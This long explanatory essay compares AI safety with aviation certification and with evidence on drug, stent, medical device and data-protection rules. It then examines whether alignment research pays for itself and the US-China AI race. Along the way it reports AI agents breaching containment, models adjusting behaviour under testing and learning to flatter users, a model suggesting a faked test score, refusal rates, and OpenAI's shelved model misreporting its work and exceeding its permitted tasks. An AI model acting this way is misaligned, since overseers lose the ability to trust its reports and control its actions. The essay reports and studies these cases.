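Before the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service, 70% of American travellers in one survey said they would hesitate to book a seat on it, and only 14% expected to fly on it within six months, according to Travel Weekly. Four weeks after its return, The Independent reported that passengers seemed content to board. *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes*, an MIT thesis, had found no statistically significant avoidance in airline bookings on the two routes it examined. Airlines stayed wary longer than passengers did. By 2024, after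 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight, Airbus had nearly 62% of the market for single-aisle jets, the Cato Institute reports.

Outside evaluators of AI models could end up in the FAA's position, since the developer knows the model best and decides what to tell them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give evaluators the same access as employees, which addresses part of this problem if the evaluators know which changes to ask about.

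### What carries over to AI

Certification works for aircraft because engineers can define failures clearly, such as a wing breaking. Whether a chatbot has given dangerous chemistry advice depends on who is asking and what they already know, and people reasonably disagree about it. The two-sensor calculation also fails for AI, because it assumes independent failures. Two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and even models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. A second model that checks the first therefore adds less safety than a second sensor, and nobody knows how much less.

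Aircraft designs also change slowly, while a developer may update a model every few weeks, so a year-long test would certify a model that customers had stopped using. A capable model may notice a test and adjust its behaviour, which an aircraft cannot do. The software around the model, such as the refund agent's spending block, is the part most like an aircraft component.

Incident reporting depends less on these similarities between aviation and AI, because it needs only people who notice mistakes and a safe place to report them. AI researchers and think tanks borrow it more readily than any other part of the aviation system. CNAS's central system for reporting incidents is one example. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, presented aviation's failure records as a model for the database. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drawing on aviation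 and other fields, has proposed combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and complaints from the public.

The AI Incident Database relies mostly on news stories, so it leaves out the kind of near misses that made NASA's system valuable. If anyone at Anthropic noticed its models' first breaches in April 2026, a confidential channel could have let them warn OpenAI three months before OpenAI's own agents got out, much as word of United's near miss could have warned TWA.

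Pilots file reports partly because doing so can protect them from a penalty. AI engineers have no federal licence to lose, so a government has less to offer them in return for reporting their mistakes. It could promise companies leniency, but only if it first had the power to punish them. Voluntary reporting is therefore harder to separate from regulation than its supporters sometimes imply.

Someone also has to act on the reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched records from before the crash and found more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport, including 85 when they had come very close.

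## Whether safety rules grew or shrank other technology markets

Commercial aviation grew under strict safety rules, but nobody can observe how it would have grown without them. Economists have better evidence about medicines, medical devices and software, because governments have changed the rules for them suddenly or applied different rules to the same product. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, Jason Crawford argues that people should no more oppose AI safety work than they oppose seat belts, fire alarms or drug trials. Few people still oppose seat belts, but economists have argued for 50 years about whether the American law behind most drug trials did more harm than good.

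### How lemons drive out good products

The claim that regulation builds markets rests on a 1970 paper about used cars by the economist George Akerlof. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a "lemon", a bad car, and the buyer doesn't. Suppose half the cars on offer are good and half are lemons, with these values:

| | Worth to its owner | Worth to a buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good car | $8,000 | $10,000 |
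| Lemon | $3,000 | $4,000 |

Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should sell. But a buyer who can't tell good cars from lemons will pay at most the average value, $7,000, and owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers then realize that only lemons are left and offer no more than $4,000. The good cars, half of the total, go unsold, although each sale would have created $2,000 of value.

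An honest inspector who charges $300 a car can revive the market for good cars, since a certified good car sells for up to $10,000. An inspector who passes every good car but also half the lemons can't, because one passed car in three is then a lemon and the average passed car is worth $8,000 to a buyer. A good car's owner wants at least that much, so nothing is left to pay the inspector. An accurate inspection that cost $2,500 would also fail, because it would leave the owner at most $7,500. If four cars in five were good to begin with, buyers would pay up to $8,800 for an unchecked car, and the market would work without an inspector.

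### Proof that a drug works

Ariel Katz's *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (2007) applies Akerlof's theory to medicines. In 1891 the makers of the Carbolic Smoke Ball promised £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still caught influenza. The ball gave off fumes of carbolic acid, a poison that does nothing against influenza. Patients had trouble telling the few useful medicines of the time from products like this. They would have trouble today as well, because people often recover without treatment and only a trial on many patients can show that a drug works. Economists call such products credence goods because buyers can't judge their quality even after using them.

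Until 1962 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 180 days to block a new drug if its maker hadn't shown that it was safe. Congress then required proof of effectiveness as well, removed the deadline and gave the FDA control over how companies ran their trials. Congress acted after thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the old law.

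In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 drug law, he fitted a formula to the years before it, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already invented. The formula predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the 1960s, so he blamed the whole shortfall on the law.

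That formula is based on only 15 years of data. Launches had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and his result depends on the formula correctly predicting that they would have recovered without the law. The economic historian Peter Temin, whom Katz cites, thought the law took effect too gradually to have caused the drop of the early 1960s. Peltzman's comparison with Britain is harder to dismiss. American companies introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61, but only about half as many as the British in 1966–71.

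Peltzman also examined whether the drugs that no longer reached the market were bad ones. Using later ratings by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of the 80 rated drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or poorer value than an existing drug, against 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The yearly average fell from about five poor drugs to about one, and from 21 useful drugs to 12. If the law caused both falls, it kept out four poor drugs a year, but also nine useful ones. Doctors had also been learning to avoid poor drugs on their own, since those drugs' market share shrank by about 13% a year. Peltzman estimated that the net harm to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all American spending on drugs. This figure excludes unsafe drugs, which he covered in a separate study.

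Katz replies that such calculations omit the value of FDA approval as a certificate. A drug company that loses years of patent protection to trials may still earn more because doctors trust the result, just as a student who gives up years of wages for a degree may earn more overall. Trials also cost less for a good drug than for a doubtful one, so a good drug faces fewer competitors. Peltzman had anticipated this argument in a footnote. He reasoned that if certification raised demand by more than the trials cost, the number of new drugs would rise, but in the 1960s it fell.

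Approvals recovered under the same law, to 18.5 a year in the 1980s and 27.4 in the 1990s. Companies had learned to work with the rules, and advances in biology had made more drugs possible. The FDA also got faster once Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for reviewers. Its median time to approve a standard drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, so part of the delay that critics blamed on the law came from a shortage of staff. Katz doesn't measure the benefits he describes, and presents his paper as a research agenda.

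### Stents on both sides of the Atlantic

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) measures what safety testing is worth to buyers of coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery in the heart. It studies hospital purchases from 2004 to 2013. The United States required large trials to show that a stent worked, while the European Union only required private certifiers to check that it was safe. On average, American doctors had 11 stents to choose from and European doctors had 39. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

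Companies often ran the American trials while selling the same stent in Europe, so European doctors could learn from the results. As those trials went on, European hospitals used the stents more, and usage became steadier. Stents that weren't in American trials showed neither change. The two groups had looked equally uncertain when they first went on sale, which makes it less likely that companies picked stents whose sales were about to rise.

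Grennan and Town used these patterns to model how many heart patients would receive a stent under different amounts of testing, holding prices and the range of stents fixed.

| Testing before sale | Patients examined for narrowed arteries who get a stent |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.5% |
| European requirements | 24.0% |
| European requirements plus a 12-month trial | 27.9% |
| European requirements plus a 30-month trial | 30.3% |

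Testing roughly doubles the market in this model, which is probably the strongest evidence from any industry that safety rules can help a market grow. The first row is a guess, though, because both governments required safety tests and nobody observed a market without them. Most of the gain also comes from the first tests. Once Grennan and Town count the cost of trials and the delay to patients, the best trial length is 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required, which is close to American practice. Moving to that length would gain Europe 3–6% of the total value of stents to patients and companies, or less if Europe kept learning from American trials.

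The answer depends on how informative the trials are. If a trial gave a fifth as much information, the best policy in the model would require almost no testing beyond the European minimum. Grennan and Town also warn against applying their numbers to other products. Specialists who follow the research choose stents, and before a trial the makers know little more than the doctors do. The trial therefore produces new knowledge, unlike Akerlof's inspector, who reveals what the seller was hiding.

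### When the government made approval easier

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied medical device rules that the FDA relaxed. The FDA puts devices in three classes. The maker of a Class III device needs clinical evidence, and approval costs $75 million on average. The maker of a Class II device must show that it is much like one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average. The maker of a Class I device usually only has to register it. These cost figures come from a survey of mostly young companies, which have a reason to overstate them. Rogers compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class between 1980 and 2015 with similar types that it left alone or moved later.

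When device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and applications to sell new devices rose by 140–315%, and small companies with little FDA experience responded most. When device types moved from Class II to Class I, the number of new companies rose by 72%, and procedures using the devices became 32% cheaper. Matthew Fiedler notes in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* that the starting numbers were small. A typical Class III type went from one new device every two years to nearly three a year after the change.

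The estimates also changed between versions. In ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), Rogers reported 1,000% more new manufacturers after a move from Class III to Class II, while the 2025 draft reports 600%. He also attributed a price drop of about 35% to that move, which the later draft attributes to the move from Class II to Class I. The direction of the estimates is the same in both versions and supports the accelerationists.

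Most surprisingly, Rogers found that serious injuries and malfunctions didn't clearly rise after devices left Class III, and fell after devices left Class II. He argues that FDA clearance had given companies a defence in court, so losing it gave them more to fear from lawsuits. The safety gains were concentrated among large companies, which can't escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. If he is right, pressure from the courts replaced the FDA's rules, so the result is weak evidence about a market with neither. Rogers studied only established devices, and he warns that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a device fails can make it more dangerous.

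The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found that fear of harm pushes companies towards safer designs. When American states capped the damages that patients could win from doctors, patents on medical devices fell by about 14%, apparently because doctors had less need for equipment that prevents mistakes. After news in 2009 that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation, manufacturers developed more ways to limit the dose. But liability can also reduce invention. Lawsuits over faulty jaw implants led big chemical companies to stop supplying materials for implants of all kinds, and patents on implants fell by roughly a third compared with other devices.

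Loosening a rule can also increase one kind of abundance while reducing another. *Peltzman Revisited* examines a 2017 change that made it easier to manufacture generic drugs, the cheap copies that appear once a patent ends. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper copies make new drugs less profitable, but by the paper's estimate, patients gained more from lower prices than they lost from having fewer new drugs.

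### Data protection and missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists followed about four million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by half. Google's store is global, so the economists had no similar store without the GDPR for comparison. Google was also tightening its own rules in the same period.

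Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment deals for European start-ups with deals for American ones. In an early version of their study, the number of European deals fell by about 18% relative to the American number. They measured only the short run, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

Some of the missing apps, such as those that made money by selling users' locations, were no great loss. But Janssen and her colleagues argue that halving launches also removes future successes, because nobody can predict which apps will succeed, and they estimate that users lost about a third of the value they got from apps. A supporter of the GDPR could fairly say that it protects a right and was never meant to increase the number of apps, but they would then be giving up the claim that it builds markets. Users see much the same consent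 box whether a developer is careful or careless with data, so the GDPR added costs without helping them find the careful developers.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with diet and medicine. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors infused him with a modified virus carrying a working copy of his faulty gene, and he died four days later. The FDA found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules and had failed to report earlier side effects properly, and in January 2000 it halted the university's gene therapy trials. The government increased its monitoring of the whole field, and many investors left. The FDA didn't approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017.

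Safety advocates can argue that one careful team could have prevented the backlash that followed Gelsinger's death. The size of its effect is unknown, because gene therapy might have slowed anyway. The early trials had helped very few patients, and in 2002 a child in a French trial developed leukaemia because of the treatment, which set the field back again. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania trial, began looking for safer viruses. His laboratory found the one now used to deliver Zolgensma, a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants, which the FDA approved in 2019. The accident may therefore have delayed gene therapy and also led researchers to the tools that made it work.

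### Rules that might pay for themselves

In 1991 Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, proposed that well-designed pollution rules can make companies more competitive by pushing managers to find savings they had overlooked. Economists split this "Porter hypothesis" into a weak version, in which rules cause companies to innovate, and a strong version, in which the innovation more than covers the cost of complying. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected in 1995 that companies usually find easy profits without a regulator's help.

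In 2013, Stefan Ambec and colleagues reviewed 20 years of studies and found good support for the weak version and mixed results for the strong one. In 2018, Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb combined 103 studies and found that the most common result was no detectable effect on competitiveness. Positive results were more likely for countries than for single companies. This agrees with Berger and Oehlsen's view that society can gain from a safety measure that isn't profitable for the company adopting it.

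### Information and fixed cost

| Rule or change | How researchers studied it | Effect on innovation | Effect on quality or sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof that drugs work (US, 1962) | Forecast from earlier years, comparison with Britain | New drugs fell from 41.5 to 16.1 a year | Fewer poor drugs, but a net loss to patients like a 5–10% tax |
| Longer stent trials (US, compared with EU) | Same stents under two sets of rules, plus a model | 11 stents on sale instead of 39 | Doctors used tested stents more |
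| Easier approval of established devices (US, 1980–2015) | Reclassified devices against similar ones | Patents and applications up 140–315% after leaving Class III | No clear rise in injuries, and a fall for low-risk devices |
| Caps on malpractice damages (US states) | States with caps against states without | Device patents fell about 14% | Not measured |
| GDPR (EU, 2018) | Apps before and after, European deals against American | App launches halved, start-up deals fell about 18% | A third of apps disappeared |
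| Closer monitoring of gene therapy (US, 2000) | History without a comparison group | Slower, by an unknown amount | Safer viruses, years later |
| Pollution rules (many countries) | Reviews of many studies | Usually more innovation | Companies often don't recover the cost |

Rules seem to help a market when buyers can't judge quality and the required tests give them useful information, and to shrink it when they add a fixed cost but no information. A $75 million approval adds $7.50 to the price of a product with ten million buyers and $7,500 to the price of one with 10,000, so fixed costs fall hardest on small companies and unusual products. Doctors learned a lot from the expensive stent trials, but less from the approvals that Rogers studied, which were also expensive, because they already knew the devices. The 1962 drug law helped the market in one way and shrank it in another, which is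 probably why people still argue about it.

The pattern fits pollution rules poorly because pollution mostly harms people who didn't buy the product. It also fits gene therapy poorly because the field had no products on the market in 1999. Most of the remaining cases are medical, so the pattern may not apply to software.

### Where AI models fit

Users can check everyday AI for themselves. Its market resembles the car market in which four cars in five are good, and it has grown without an inspector. A model used by a bank or hospital, where rare failures are serious and hard to spot, is closer to a credence good, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using it. An accurate test could enlarge that market.

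Nobody knows whether the current tests are accurate enough, since AI models change quickly and may recognise when they are being tested. In Grennan and Town's model, the right amount of testing depends on how much people learn from each trial. No one has measured how much people learn from AI evaluations, or how much buyers change their minds after reading them.

The fixed cost of a test matters less for frontier AI than for most products. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford a $75 million approval, although the same cost could bankrupt a start-up that adapts someone else's model for dentists. A rule that covers only the largest developers avoids most of the damage that the GDPR seems to have done to small ones. Rogers's results support the accelerationist case for light rules on established uses, such as translation, but not on new frontier models,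 whose faults people are still discovering.

AI developers could also learn from use more easily than stent makers can. Grennan and Town found that doctors learned almost nothing about stents from using them, because nobody systematically tracked the later health of patients who received each stent. If doctors had learned as much from ordinary use as from a trial, at no extra cost, Europe could have skipped the longer trials and gained up to 18% in total value. AI developers can already record what their models do, so requiring them to publish failures might inform buyers without delaying a release, though it would come too late for an irreversible failure.

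Akerlof's theory covers only harm to the buyer. If a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, a company that bought the model to answer customers' emails is no worse off than anyone else, so it has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses. The closest precedent for rules against that kind of harm is pollution regulation, which has usually produced safer technology, but often at the regulated companies' expense.

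## The claim that alignment research pays for itself

Some safety advocates think alignment research costs companies less than pollution control does, because a model that does what its users intend is also a better product. They argue that the alignment tax can therefore be negative. The software company AE Studio, which also does alignment research, has made this argument in essays for AI researchers and politicians.

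### Measuring the tax

The alignment tax, measured in lost capability, depends on what the same money and computing power would otherwise have achieved. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test and its developer has $10 million left for training. Spending it all on capability would raise the score to 76%, while spending half on alignment would raise it to 73%. The tax is the three-point difference between those two results, even though the aligned model scores higher than the original. If the aligned model had reached 78%, the tax would have been minus two points.

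Researchers often measure something else. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define a "safety tax" on reasoning as

tax = max(score before safety training − score after it, 0)

Under this definition, the tax is zero for the developer in the example, since 73% is more than 70%. The formula counts any gain as zero, so the tax can't be negative. To show that alignment work pays for itself, a study has to make a comparison at equal cost, and few do.

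### One essay for two audiences

In February 2025, just after Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he wanted to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, AE Studio published two versions of an essay. The version for an online forum on AI safety called alignment the "clean energy" of AI. The other, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025), addressed conservatives.

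| | For AI safety readers | For conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main analogy | Solar and wind power, once an expensive luxury and now often cheaper than fossil fuels | The F-16, a light fighter that military leaders at first thought impractical |
| Example of falling costs | Solar panels, from $100 a watt in the 1970s to under $0.30 | Precision guidance, from million-dollar prototypes to affordable parts |
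| Conservatives | "Them" | "Us conservatives" |
| Superintelligent AI | A footnote says these methods probably won't be enough to align it | No such warning |
| A global pause | A footnote says it may become plausible | Not mentioned |

In both versions, AE Studio argues that alignment makes models more useful, that developers who see this will adopt it for profit, and that governments should fund neglected research to speed this up. Changing an analogy to suit an audience is ordinary advocacy, but dropping the warning about superintelligence matters more, because a congressional aide who read only the second version wouldn't learn that AE Studio doubts these methods would work on the most dangerous systems.

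The analogies to solar power and the F-16 better support a more modest claim than that alignment already pays for itself. They suit the claim that it might become profitable after someone else has paid to develop it. Solar power was a bad buy for most customers for decades, and governments subsidised it until it became cheap. The designers of the F-16 wanted a simple dogfighter, but the Air Force added radar and ground-attack equipment over their objections, and the heavier plane sold around the world.

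The essay's evidence is a list of ten research papers. According to Rosenblatt's summaries, four report better results in mathematics, common-sense questions or planning, and only two report making a model's answers less harmful. Even a developer with no interest in safety would want a method that makes a model check its sums. Another paper on the list, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), is about reducing the loss of abilities that RLHF can cause in a model.

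### How preference training works

Both versions of the essay rely most on preference training, which researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has four steps:

1. The developer starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If someone asks it how to boil an egg, it may reply with more cookery questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.
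2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
3. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. If one answer scores x points more than another, the reward model is predicting that a person will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^−x). A one-point lead means 73%, and a three-point lead means 95%.
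4. The developer trains the first model by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The penalty limits how much the model forgets. Suppose the model gives a vague answer to a question nine times in ten and a helpful one the other time, and the reward model scores the helpful one a point higher. Under the usual formula, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/penalty) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The model then gives the helpful answer 23% of the time with a penalty of 1, and 94% of the time with a penalty of 0.2. A low penalty lets the model learn faster, but it also lets the model lose abilities that the raters weren't checking.

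*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* reports that raising the penalty only partly prevented this forgetting, and that averaging the model's weights from before and after preference training worked much better.

Preference training can only reward what raters notice, so it teaches a model to give answers that look good to them. This covers much of what users want, but alignment also means doing what people intend when nobody is checking.

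### The results of 2022

The best-known evidence that preference training is worth its cost is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study, by Long Ouyang and colleagues. Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Tuning the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, which made it a very cost-effective way to please users.

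The tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax. They recovered much of it by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training. The study also compared how well the models followed instructions, which GPT-3 had never learned to do, so the raters' preference doesn't show that the small model knew as much as the big one.

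Later that year Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the tax depended on model size. Preference training made their small models worse at a wide range of tests. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better after the training when given no worked examples, and about equally well when given a few. The training therefore seems to have made existing knowledge easier to use rather than adding to it. Rosenblatt quotes the Anthropic paper's conclusion that "our alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large models".

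One objection is that preference training rewards answers both for being helpful and for being harmless. If a developer told raters to ignore harm, the model would probably be just as capable, and more useful to people who dislike refusals. Training for helpfulness could then account for the whole gain, and training for harmlessness could make the model less useful to some people.

This claim is hard to settle because "alignment" can overlap with "capability." *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, points out that programmers intend a chess program to win, so a program that wins more often is both more capable and more aligned. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* defines capability work as enhancing and expanding what AI systems can do, and preference training does that too. If any improvement in doing what users want counts as alignment, then alignment research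 obviously pays for itself, but the claim no longer has much bearing on safety.

### Safety scores that follow capability

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues studied a similar problem in safety tests. They gave dozens of models a single score for general capability, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on each safety test. Results on many of the tests mostly rose with capability, including those on a quiz about common misconceptions, which a better-informed model will pass more often. Other tests did not show this pattern. On tests of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, for example, more capable models were more dangerous.

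Ren and colleagues warned of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. The gains in honesty or ethics may still be worth having, since a model that knows more repeats fewer falsehoods. But developers will make those gains anyway as they build more capable models, so they don't need safety research or a government grant to get them.

This is a practical problem for one of Rosenblatt's proposals, which would give computing credits, grants or favourable contracts to companies that adopt the best alignment methods. A company could be rewarded for work it had already planned. To prevent this, the government would need safety tests that a model can't do better on just by becoming more capable.

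### Losses in reasoning models

The clearest evidence of a positive tax comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety data. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. Conversely, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research showing that training on chains of thought can severely weaken a model's safety.

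These results mostly come from adding safety training after the reasoning training, and researchers have since found methods that harm reasoning less. One method freezes the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. Sun and colleagues instead train on safety and reasoning together. At each step they calculate which change to the model would most improve its safety and which would most improve its reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that would hurt reasoning and keep the rest, so each small step should reduce reasoning ability very little. They report success on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The model learns less about safety whenever the two goals conflict, so they also choose reasoning examples that conflict with safety as little as possible.

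Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, studied the opposite problem of how to teach a model a new skill without making it less aligned. In one experiment they taught a small model to find greatest common divisors. Users in the training data sometimes asked the model to confirm an answer they proposed, and those answers were always right. The model got better at mathematics, including a related operation it hadn't practised, but it also learned to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine.

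The researchers then tried seven ways of preventing this with a small set of extra examples, in which the assistant corrected users' mistakes about capital cities. They consistently found that giving the extra examples enough weight to stop the bad behaviour also reduced what the model learned. The best method penalised the model for drifting from the original model's answers on the extra examples. Results varied too much between runs for the mathematics experiment to rank the methods precisely. In the other experiment, the "skill" was giving bad medical advice, so the results are weak evidence about capability.

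The trade-off between learning a skill and avoiding a bad habit doesn't look fixed. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tests whether a newer method reduces that penalty. The method temporarily attaches a component that already has the bad habit, so that training pushes the model less toward learning it, and removes the component afterward. This reportedly gave a better trade-off. The paper's scoring gives no credit for learning the skill better than ordinary safe training would teach it, so the results can show a smaller penalty but not a net gain.

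### Two larger studies

The best recent evidence for AE Studio's claim comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of computing power, a control that most studies lack. One model received only standard training. For the other, they replaced 5% of that training with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution about risk and openness to correction.

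| Test | Standard training | With 5% alignment training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Realistic software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains in science and software are too large to come from a lucky choice of test questions, but the other two gains could. The model with alignment training also did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and benefit to users, and significantly worse on three.

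Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that they found no loss of capability, and they don't explain the gains. The second model may have done better because it cheated less. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with a program that has to pass a test, and the model with standard training suggests faking the score. A habit like that would hurt a model on software tasks with hidden tests. The study also seems to compare a single training run of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The second model was also more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the first.

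Anthropic's evidence is less encouraging than its headline. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods to fix ten faults in small models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents proposed about 1,600 methods, and the best ones reduced all ten faults. A method counted only if it passed a check on three capability tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions.

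The check used only 200 or 300 questions per test, so a model could lose about 11 points without failing. Catching a three-point fall would take around 4,000 questions. Chen and colleagues say the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". General knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight of the ten winning methods, and mathematics scores for seven. But scores for following instructions fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. If the methods had no real effect, ten falls out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because several of the methods started from the same model and so shared any luck in its original score.

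Twenty-eight experienced human researchers also contributed ideas for fixing seven of the faults. For three of these faults, none of their ideas both passed the capability check and made progress on every safety test. Fixing a fault without breaking something else seems difficult even for specialists.

The alignment tax may fall faster in money and time than in lost capability. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the study's human researchers. In a separate trial, an agent had 60 hours to improve an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a test of behaviour, close to the released model's 72%. Nobody has tested whether such fixes survive the extensive training that usually follows.

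### Work that sells, work that permits a release, and work that only costs

These studies disagree partly because they use "alignment" to mean different things. Some alignment work improves the product in ways a buyer can see. A refund agent that follows the company's policy and reports honestly what it did is worth more than one that doesn't. Preference training for helpfulness is in this category, and perhaps OpenAI's 5% is too.

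Other alignment research earns money only because a developer won't release a model without it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its permitted tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

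According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less often on hard tasks, but it also carried on without asking for permission. The persistence that made it more useful was closely related to the behavior that made it unsafe. OpenAI will keep the underlying model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, which also reports that Anthropic released a new model on the same day as the announcement.

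Whether alignment work pays for itself depends on what the developer would have done without it. Suppose a model would earn $500 million a month, and teaching it to stay within its permissions takes two months and costs $50 million. If the developer would never release the model without this work, the $50 million makes all of the model's future income possible. If it would have released the model anyway, the work costs $1.05 billion, including two months of lost sales. OpenAI chose its own standard for release. If it had chosen a lower one, or a rival had pressured it into doing so, the same training would have looked like a pure loss.

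Other alignment work costs money without improving the product. Training a model to refuse to help with a pathogen doesn't make it more useful to buyers, and the model will sometimes refuse a legitimate biologist. A search for hidden goals that finds none leaves the model unchanged. Developers may still do this work out of conscience, or because they fear lawsuits or a ruined reputation.

### If it pays, why does anyone need persuading?

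If alignment research pays for itself by improving products, companies will do it without prompting, and it may speed up the race that safety advocates worry about. Some advocates already blame preference training for speeding it up. GPT-3 was a curiosity for programmers, while ChatGPT, which used preference training, attracted a surge of users and investment. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique, replied in 2023 that avoiding it would have gained little time. He thought other companies would soon have made chatbots useful anyway, and that progress would then have come more abruptly.

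The claim that alignment research pays for itself is false for research that doesn't improve the product, including the research safety advocates most want. A chief executive who believes the claim will fund the profitable research and has no reason to fund the rest.

Alignment research can pay for itself across the industry as a whole and still go unfunded. As with preventing accidents, each developer gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals can copy an alignment method once someone publishes it. A government grant makes sense in that case. This is probably the best argument for AE Studio's request for public money, though AE Studio does this kind of research and could expect to receive some of the money.

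AE Studio also argues that companies will build more capable models regardless, so it's better if the easiest way to do so is also the safer one. A method that improves both safety and capability could then replace methods that improve only capability. But developers can often use both kinds of method, and even a very good alignment method doesn't make an unsafe system harder to build.

Rosenblatt also suggests requiring data centres on federal land to reserve part of their computing power for alignment research. That could support work that no company would fund on its own. But his proposal covers only "capability-friendly" research, which companies already have the most reason to fund.

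## The argument that safety helps the United States compete with China

AE Studio's essay for conservatives compared alignment to a fighter plane, presumably because many conservatives see AI mainly as a contest with China that the United States must win. This view is now common in Washington. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In September 2026 President Trump answered calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

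Accelerationists usually cite the race with China as a reason to reject safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Andreessen's claim that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins "global dominance". Safety advocates who accept that there is a race reply that the more careful country is more likely to win. Their reasons concern customers, soldiers, spies, chips and the spread of technology, and not all of these reasons are compatible.

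### Testing the competition

If foreign companies and governments choose AI they can rely on, careful testing helps American developers sell abroad. An opinion piece in Observer comes close to this argument. It compares tested models with "enterprise grade" software, which suppliers have hardened so that large organisations can use it with confidence. The piece argues that safety and competitiveness needn't conflict.

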